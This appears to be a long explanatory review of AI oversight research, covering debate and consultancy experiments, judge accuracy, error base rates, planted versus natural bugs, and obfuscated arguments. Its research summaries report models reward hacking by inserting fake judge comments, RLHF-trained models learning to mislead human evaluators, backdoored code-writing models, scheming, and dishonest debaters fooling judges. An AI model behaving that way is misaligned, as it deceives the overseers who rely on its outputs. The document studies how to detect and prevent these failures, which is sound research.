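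The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The model being trained started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

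In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In debate, the same model also learned to play a critic that read the solution and replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Another run rewarded the model for matching the true answers, as an approximate upper limit.

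At its best, the model's accuracy on the test problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the baseline and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The difference between debate and the baseline is only about two points. It comes from four debate runs with somewhat different settings and three baseline runs, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics make the difference look more certain than it is.

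What happened after the peak matters more. To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TN as the number of wrong solutions that the judge rejects,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge's reliability equals 1 if every verdict is right and is about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the baseline, it fell steadily during training, and the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's accuracy declined. With debate, reliability stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

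The baseline model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Over the full training run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Some of debate's stability may simply come from slower learning. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch of training examples taught the model to write solutions. This alone could have delayed reward hacking, but it would not so easily explain why the model reached a higher peak.

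The peak figures also make the baseline look better than it would be in practice. Developers could get 72.6% from it only by stopping training at the right moment, and they would need an answer key to know when that was. Without a key, they might train for too long without noticing. A method that stays near its peak would then be more useful than a two-point lead suggests.

The critics learned to point out real gaps in solutions but also, less helpfully, to complain about ambiguous wording in the problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These complaints occasionally won some of the judge's votes but rarely a majority. Competition problems seldom have two sensible readings, so the judge could usually dismiss such complaints. When a decision really is ambiguous, a critic could make a similar complaint about almost any answer, and the judge would have less reason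 to dismiss it.

### Saturated tasks and unclear tasks

A test task is saturated when models answer nearly all of its questions correctly, apart from those with a wrong answer key. Oversight protocols can then differ only slightly in their scores, and the judge may not need help.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells et al. (2026), who also trained models to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. In that experiment, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Wells et al. used MATH, an easier dataset. The model had largely mastered it before training and was already good at judging solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells et al. limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weaker.

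The different results may be due mainly to word limits rather than the easier dataset, though. Before Kenton and colleagues introduced these limits, their own critic also overwhelmed the judge by writing at great length. They now think that critics will learn to exploit judges unless something restrains them. The limits have a drawback, because a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

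As models saturate existing tasks, researchers have to look for harder ones, and many of those have unreliable answer keys. Elasky and colleagues dropped four datasets, including the first version of ARC-AGI, because models had saturated them, and three more because the answers were of poor quality. The remaining tasks are hard for current models but have answers that a program can check, so they are an even narrower selection than the tasks in earlier experiments.

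One of the rejected datasets, BigCodeBench, contains 1,140 Python programming tasks. In an earlier experiment with it, judges accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests after following a debate, but only 30% after seeing just the solution. Elasky and colleagues attribute this to unclear task descriptions and faulty tests. They had AI models review every task, and the models flagged problems in 646. The most common problem, in 552 tasks, was a description with two or more reasonable readings.

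One description said that a series should match the number of days in a date range, including both the first and last days. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, which was wrong according to the answer key. The researchers changed the description to agree with the test. In total, they revised 768 tasks and excluded four so that each remaining description would have only one reading.

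Some of the solutions the judges accepted were reasonable, so the 90% does not show that debate misled them. But unclear tasks can reverse a ranking, since debate scored far worse than showing the judge the solution on this dataset and as well or better on clean programming problems. Revising the tasks, like repairing other answer keys, also removed the cases that could show how debate performs when a task is ambiguous.

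### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Competition mathematics problems have unambiguous answers, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. A solution may contain a false step and still end with the right number because errors cancel out or the model guessed well. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues saw a proposer find the right answer to a problem about a sequence after asserting the most important step without proof, and the critic accepted that step.

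The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* used olympiad problems from the previous few months because the model might have memorised answers to older ones. It reports that even on these, models reached correct answers through nonsensical steps.

Scoring judges against a key that marks only final answers weakens the link between good criticism and a good score. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions have the right final answer, but 14 of those 70 depend on a false step. A judge who accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one would disagree with the key on those 14 and score 86%, while a judge who ignored the reasoning and recognised the right final answers would score 100%.

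Asking the judge to decide only whether the final answer is right makes debate harder than it needs to be. Kenton and colleagues gave their judge this task. If the critic exposed a false step, the judge still did not know whether the answer was wrong, and might have had to solve the whole problem to find out. Debate was meant to let a judge settle a large question by checking one small step. Experiments that score only the final answer may therefore understate how much debate can help a judge who is supposed to assess the reasoning.

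Elasky and colleagues at first left mathematics out of their results for this reason and suggested grading each part of a solution instead. They added mathematics in June 2026 but still scored final answers. Accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pairing and 5.0 points for gpt-oss, but the difference was not significant for the smaller Qwen pairing.

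Part of that gain came from consultancy making judges worse. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 68.2% after consultancy, 74.6% after debate, and 75.0% when it saw only the solution, so it did about as well without debate.

### Whether the results carry over to fuzzy tasks

Neither team claims to have shown that debate works on fuzzy tasks. Elasky and colleagues call transfer to such tasks a hypothesis that their experiments did not test. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from a persuasive or flattering argument. Google DeepMind's summary of the training study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, still presents the result as a potentially hopeful direction for fuzzy tasks.

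Elasky and colleagues propose that a developer run a small audit before using debate on a new kind of work. The developer would label a sample of the target tasks and measure whether the critic judges them more accurately than the judge does alone. The developer would then run some short debates and read them to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If either test fails, adding more rounds of debate is unlikely to help.

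This is better than relying on a score from programming problems, but a small sample can detect only a large advantage. With 100 labelled tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The labels are a bigger difficulty, because a developer who keeps only the decisions that experts can easily label will have built another curated test. The audit could not measure the critic's accuracy on contested decisions, but a developer could still read the debates without an answer key and see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or simply repeats them.

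## How often the AI is wrong, and whether its errors are planted

Any test of a judge needs some wrong answers, and the experimenter decides how many. In most debate and consultancy experiments, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. People who use an AI assistant at work see wrong answers much less often. The same accuracy figure therefore means different things in the two settings, even if the judge behaves identically in both.

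Suppose a judge rejects 80% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, then

accuracy = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.8w

| Per 1,000 answers | Half wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 450 | 855 |
| Right answers rejected | 50 | 95 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 10 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85% | 89.5% |
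| Accuracy of accepting everything | 50% | 95% |

When half of the answers are wrong, 18% of the answers the judge accepts are wrong (100 of 550). When 5% are wrong, that figure falls to about 1%, but 70% of the answers the judge rejects are correct (95 of 135). The judge's overall accuracy is higher than in the first case, but accepting every answer would be more accurate still. This is true whenever fewer than one answer in nine is wrong.

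The judge may still be worth using. It stops 40 of the 50 wrong answers but also rejects 95 right ones, so it does more good than harm if letting a wrong answer through is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is surely true for drug doses, but probably not for newsletter headlines.

The example assumes that the judge is equally good at spotting errors however rare they are, but people are not. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and they also raised fewer false alarms. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of items, and pooling more people's judgements did not lower the miss rate.

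If the rarity of errors had a similar effect on the invented judge, it might reject only 50% of wrong answers and accept 97% of right ones. With 5% of answers wrong, its accuracy would rise from 89.5% to about 94.7%, but it would accept 25 wrong answers per 1,000 answers judged instead of 10. Experiments in which half the answers are wrong may therefore understate a judge's overall accuracy in ordinary use and overstate the share of errors it would catch.

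### The case for even odds

Researchers have good reason to make half of the answers wrong. As *Confirmation bias* points out, an even split gives an experiment equal power to detect differences on right and wrong answers. In a test of 200 answers with 5% wrong, the judge would see only ten errors. If it caught eight of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. An even split would give it 100 errors, and catching 80 of those would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%.

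When half of the AI's answers are wrong, a judge who accepts every answer scores no better than chance. Researchers can reweight the result for a different share of wrong answers, but only if they know the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers separately. For example, a judge who rejects 90% of wrong answers and accepts 80% of right ones would score 85% if half the answers were wrong, but only 80.5% if 5% were wrong.

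Some real overseers do face a high share of errors, because an organisation may ask people to review only the answers the AI is unsure about. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions sent to people. Showing these people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

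Another drawback of assigning the wrong side is that the AI has to defend answers it would not have chosen. When a model makes its own mistake, something probably makes the wrong answer look right, and the same thing may fool the judge. A wrong answer that the experimenter picks may lack that appeal. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by using open consultancy as their baseline.

### People who knew the AI was usually right

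*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and others, studied judges in conditions closer to ordinary use. It first re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with a chat assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who did not. Participants did best when they sent no messages, and did worse if they had reset the conversation at least once. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

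Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain. People alone scored 57.2% on questions with four options, as if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. The assistant alone also scored 57.2%. If it did equally well on the questions that people didn't know, the strategy would have an accuracy of

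0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants could have achieved their score of 75.4% without ever judging whether the assistant's reasoning was sound. The evidence is not conclusive, because people probably also talk for longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, where participants could not have known the answers in advance, the length of the conversation made no significant difference. If the explanation is right, the gain on MMLU will shrink as models improve, since there will be fewer questions that a person can answer and the model cannot.

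For their first new experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people through the website Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They made a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. Participants knew the model was usually right. Its direct answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation.

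Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. Those who read arguments for both sides scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. Only the second group scored significantly below the model.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* gives enough detail to estimate how participants would have scored if half of the model's answers had been wrong. They answered correctly in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases in which the model's direct answer was wrong, though in 20 of those 72 the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Their overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. If these rates had stayed the same, they would have scored about 60%, ten points higher than blind trust. In the actual experiment, they scored four points lower than blind trust.

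Reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, with no clear loss on the others. This is mildly encouraging for debate, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Its 106 participants, freelancers based in the United Kingdom, worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each option, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were in fact correct. Half of the participants also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban verb.

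Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them, so again neither group did better than it would have by deferring to the AI. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with suggestions did slightly worse. This difference did not reappear among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

After doing the research, which should have exposed some of the AI's mistakes, participants on average became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is weak evidence if one doesn't know where to look, and the suggestions were a poor guide. Experts who reviewed the suggestions accompanying the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

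Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored lower than nearly all of those participants. Ten people are too few for a reliable average, but seeing the AI's answer may have stopped some capable people from finding its mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, so the results are weak evidence about whether better oversight methods can work. They did not try debate over several rounds, every question had two options, and the judges were not experts, who might have found the answers easier to check. The researchers recommend open consultancy as a baseline for future tests. They knew of no published experiment in which another protocol had beaten it with human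 judges and a leading model as the consultant.

Studies of people overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have also found misplaced confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults.

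### Planted and naturally occurring errors

Researchers who need more errors can plant them in otherwise sound work. They then know exactly what a judge should find, which they rarely do when errors occur naturally.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at OpenAI that used both planted and unplanted flaws. People looked for flaws in summaries of a text, either alone or with eight criticisms from an AI model. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, some honestly and some with a subtle, deliberately misleading flaw.

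Judges found the planted flaws 27% of the time alone and 45% with the model's criticisms. In the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 54% of the time alone and 78% with help. Nobody knew how many of those summaries really had flaws, so the second pair of figures doesn't measure how often judges caught them, and some of the extra complaints might have been unfair. This was easier to check with the planted flaws, because the people who had written the misleading summaries could review the complaints about them. These writers considered 73% of the complaints valid when judges worked alone and 71% when judges had help.

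McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a model called CriticGPT on two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs and checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The second set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a contractor had noticed during normal rating work. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human reviews more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but only 63% on the natural ones.

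The critic's advantage over people was thus larger on planted errors, the kind it had mostly trained on. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to spot, so this larger advantage doesn't mean that planted errors are easier. But somebody had already caught all of the natural bugs studied, so the comparison left out the mistakes that get past human raters.

To look for such mistakes, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases the contractor lowered the rating substantially. Second raters who saw no criticism rated supposedly flawless answers this low only 6% of the time. The two groups are not quite comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group and its criticism may have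 led some contractors to see faults that weren't there. The difference still suggests that the first raters had missed a good number of real mistakes.

The team also tested the critic on a task with known correct answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had to choose the one that worked. The researchers had generated many solutions to find failures that were hard to recognise. The critic did not significantly help contractors with these pairs.

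*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, November 2026) directly compared planted and natural errors by having 12 AI models review code that describes digital circuits. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a bug that an AI had made while writing it, and a version with one planted change, such as a swapped operator. The models accepted the code in 28 of 504 reviews of natural bugs, but in only 9 of 504 reviews of planted bugs. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out as a single odd symbol, while an AI's own bug is part of code that looks right throughout.

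Natural errors are harder to label reliably, though. Mahmud found that six designs labeled buggy in the original collection actually worked, and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

The models' main fault was rejecting correct designs. On the remaining 114 designs, they accepted 4% of the buggy versions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. If only 5% of designs had bugs, more than four in five of their rejections would be mistaken. The best models did far better. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, accepted 3.5% of buggy versions and rejected 1.8% of correct ones. With 5% of designs buggy, it would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 95% for accepting every design.

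Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger gap between planted and natural bugs. The best model had an F1 score of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on bugs from real software projects. However, the median code change was five lines long for the planted bugs and 117 for the real ones, and the researchers extracted the labels for the real bugs automatically. These differences could account for much of the gap.

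Planted errors can be made to look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers tried to tell real bugs from bugs a model had created, and were right only 55% of the time. But they could also see the corrected code, so the test does not show whether the two kinds are equally hard to find.

The same uncertainty affects tests of AI systems that review scientific papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. All of the systems struggled to notice when something was missing, and seven errors went undetected by all of them. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how well the results carry over to natural errors, and it did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) added clean copies of papers to measure false alarms, and limited each altered copy to about four errors so that they would be nearly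 as sparse as in a typical paper. It also notes that its planted errors may not match the mix found in real papers.

### Errors that remain after training on approval

Training also changes which errors a model makes. If people reward answers that look right to them, training will tend to remove the errors they notice and leave the rest.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check the answers a model gave before and after such training. The tasks were reading questions from QuALITY and a set of programming problems. The training used automatic substitutes for human approval as rewards. For reading questions, the rewards came from models trained to predict people's judgements. For programs, they depended on passing the two simplest tests, because the researchers had seen that people mostly wrote simple tests when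 checking code.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The readers could consult the story, unlike the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates.

| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted (%) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
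| Reading, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 29.6 | 47.9 |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence about the stories and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote.

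Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting misleading models. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. Success at detecting planted misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence that a method will detect misbehaviour that nobody intended.

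In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became impossible to answer, and the model that gave the rewards never saw the story. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

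They tested these changes in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. Their critique casts doubt on how large the effect would be in normal training, but it does not overturn the measurements of how well evaluators caught errors. In the first setting, evaluators caught 59% of the original model's wrong answers but only 35% of the trained model's on the same questions. A catch rate measured on one model's errors may therefore greatly overstate how often evaluators would catch another model's errors.

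The overall error rate is even less informative when a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a judge's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce it.

One possible defence is for the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the model's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends this for AI judges, after finding that training a model against such judges could make its answers more convincing but no more correct. The defence depends on the judge being able to find a good answer on its own. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments also recorded an opinion first, but most knew little about the subject, and on average they moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

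## Questions on which the right answer cannot easily be shown to be right

Psychologists who study groups use the word "demonstrability" for the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. Debate depends on demonstrability because, even if one debater knows the truth, the judge benefits only if that debater can help the judge recognise it.

### Why one person can carry a group

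The psychologist Patrick Laughlin arranged the problems that groups solve along a spectrum from intellective to judgmental tasks. Algebra is an intellective task, because anyone who knows the rules can check a solution. Picking the best painting in a competition is a judgmental task. The jury must decide how much originality, technique and emotional force should count, and there is no fact about which painting is best until it chooses one.

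In 1986, Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions for a solution to be demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts for solving the problem.
2. The available information is sufficient to solve it within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution.

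A group asked for the area of a circle with a radius of 5 will usually meet all four. If one member works out that the area is about 78.5, the others can follow the multiplication and accept the answer. As *The more the merrier* explains, psychologists call this process "truth wins", because a group needs only one member who can solve the problem. If each of n members solves it independently with probability p, then

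probability that the group is right = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Only 10% to 20% of people working alone solve a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. At a 20% solve rate, a group of five would be right 67% of the time if one correct member were enough to convince the others, but only 6% of the time if it simply took a majority vote. Groups that discuss the puzzle do better than individuals. According to *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, the strength of the argument predicts whether one member will persuade a mistaken majority, while confidence and merely stating the right answer do not.

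An art jury fails the first condition, since its members may not agree on what makes a painting good. A manager deciding how strictly to run a team may fail the second as well, because no available information shows how the staff will react. A colleague with a better plan could not prove to the others that it was better.

Many tasks combine steps that can be shown to be right with steps that require judgement. A doctor may be able to show that a patient's symptoms rule out one disease, but have to use judgement to choose between two others that fit equally well. Debate could help with the first step but do little for the second.

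### The argument that accuracy will fall

These ideas suggest a reason why judges might do worse at work than in experiments:

1. Debate helps a judge by narrowing a dispute to a claim that the judge can check.
2. Curated tasks contain such claims by design.
3. Many real decisions do not.
4. Judges will therefore be less accurate on those decisions, even with the help of debate.

Some evidence suggests that debate works by narrowing disputes. Most of Khan and colleagues' judges said they relied on quotations, and the judge in Elasky and colleagues' tree problem changed its verdict after testing one small case. But debate may also help because it gives the judge relevant facts, or because the judge copies a critic who is usually right. Neither requires a claim that the judge can check, so debate might still help somewhat without one.

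### Obfuscated arguments

The claim that curated tasks contain checkable disputes is also only partly true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Each debater broke an answer into smaller claims, the debaters picked one to contest, and they repeated this until they reached a claim simple enough for the judge to assess.

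A dishonest debater could often defeat this procedure with an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge cannot tell the two situations apart.

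Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. The honest debater proves with a mathematical test that the number has smaller prime factors, without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could tell which one would be able to factor the number.

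A similar trick works in logic for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. Splitting each in the same way produces four claims, one of which is false, and ten rounds produce 1,024. A judge who checks one of these at random will find a true claim 99.9% of the time.

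The judge might recognize the RSA argument as dishonest because it looks so different from an honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Two honest arguments each contained about 30 claims when less than half expanded. Where the debaters disagreed about a final claim, the largest gap was between about 100% and 96% certainty. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

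All of these physics problems were supposed to have definite answers. An answer key can guarantee that an answer is right even when no one can demonstrate this to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident about many things that they could not prove in a way a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly notes that reasoning that is short for an AI may become too long for it to produce in a form humans can judge.

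Curated tasks may therefore resemble real decisions more than the argument assumes. If some benchmark questions lead to disputes that judges can't resolve, the measured accuracy already includes the resulting mistakes. The evidence from physics shows that such disputes are possible, but not how common they are. Barnes and Christiano did not report how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

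Some of the physics problems were ambiguous, so debaters could consult a "question-definer", a person who explained what a problem meant. This removed a source of difficulty, since people at work would have to resolve such ambiguities themselves.

### Judgements that remain fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why dividing up a fuzzy task may not make it checkable. One is that some of the parts will be fuzzy too. For example, developers who want to know whether a new model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) might ask how relevant an experiment on a different model is. A judge who misjudges its relevance could reach the wrong conclusion even if the experiment was flawless, and experts may disagree about relevance as much as about the original question. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they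 consider it an open question whether they are.

The other reason is that pieces of evidence may share a weakness. Suppose someone at first gives the model a 50% chance of scheming, then reads ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability falls to about 0.1%.

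Now suppose that all ten papers depend on the same assumption about how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and the papers reveal nothing, the probability of scheming is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times higher. A judge could check the papers one by one, find no mistake in any of them, and still be far too confident. The same could happen to a company that commissions ten market reports without noticing that they all used the same customer survey.

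These are arguments about what could go wrong, without measurements of how often it does. To measure this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends. The researchers on those projects had to make real judgements, and the results now provide an answer key. Questions drawn from these projects would be closer to naturally occurring decisions than exam questions are, although projects that reached a clear result are probably easier to judge than those that didn't.

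### A reply from the theory of debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that debate can overcome obfuscated arguments if the conclusion is not too sensitive to errors in a few of the supporting claims. In the paper's protocol, one debater, Alice, divides her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Her opponent, Bob, can win at once by showing that her argument is too fragile. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random by a set rule, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. After several rounds, a human judges the sub-claim that remains.

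In one example, the debaters agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that she has wrongly counted as support. When Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one of these:

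(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, she therefore cannot rely on such a narrow majority.

For other ways of combining sub-claims, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Give each sub-claim a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that any group of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. If Bob picks each sub-claim with probability tᵢ/ρ, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is wrong. Over d rounds,

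probability of catching a wrong conclusion ≥ 1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this probability is 1/64. Running the debate about 190 times would raise it to 95%. That would take many human verdicts, but far fewer than the roughly 970,000 needed to check everything with 99 sub-claims at each step.

By this measure, messy evidence can be an advantage, because a decision supported by many separate observations may still be right even if several of them are wrong. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps, by contrast, has ρ = 1,000 even if every step is correct. Debate might therefore work better on some real decisions than on some mathematics problems.

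But the reply only partly answers Bowkis and colleagues' two objections. The proof treats the human's verdict on the final sub-claim as correct, so it gives no guarantee when experts disagree about that sub-claim. It also requires the debaters to agree in advance on how to combine the sub-claims. A majority vote would count ten papers that share a doubtful assumption as ten separate votes. A better rule would give those papers less weight, but someone would have to judge how much less.

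### Contested claims about COVID-19

Experiments have started to use messier questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, first alone and then after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

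| Accuracy (%) | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate's ten-point lead came mostly from the mainstream judges. Among sceptical judges, the lead was under five points and not statistically significant. Consultancy did badly because consultants talked judges out of correct answers. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% kept their answer.

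Judges' stated confidence was still a poor indicator of the outcome even after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while always answering "50%" would score 0.25.

The judges' prior beliefs make this experiment messier than a reading test. A person who trusts masks, for instance, may reject the claim that homemade masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. But the questions were still curated. Experts had checked the original claims against scientific papers. GPT-4o and the researchers then narrowed them to 121, partly by keeping only claims that reliable sources could settle and whose answers would not change much over time. The public disagreed about these claims much more than the experts did.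 Officials early in the pandemic faced a harder problem, because they had to make recommendations before the evidence existed.

### Unfamiliar science and technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each pair, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. There was no source text and no tool for verifying quotations.

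About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. A judge who believes this is more likely to think that US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when people read a debate on their own and then answered the same question again. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

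The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was less than eight points above guessing. With roughly 100 people per condition, the margin of error is about ten points. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

Another condition offers an unplanned test of demonstrability. Groups of two to four people discussed a question for up to ten minutes after reading a debate about it. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If truth had won and the members' mistakes had been independent, groups of three would have reached

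1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%

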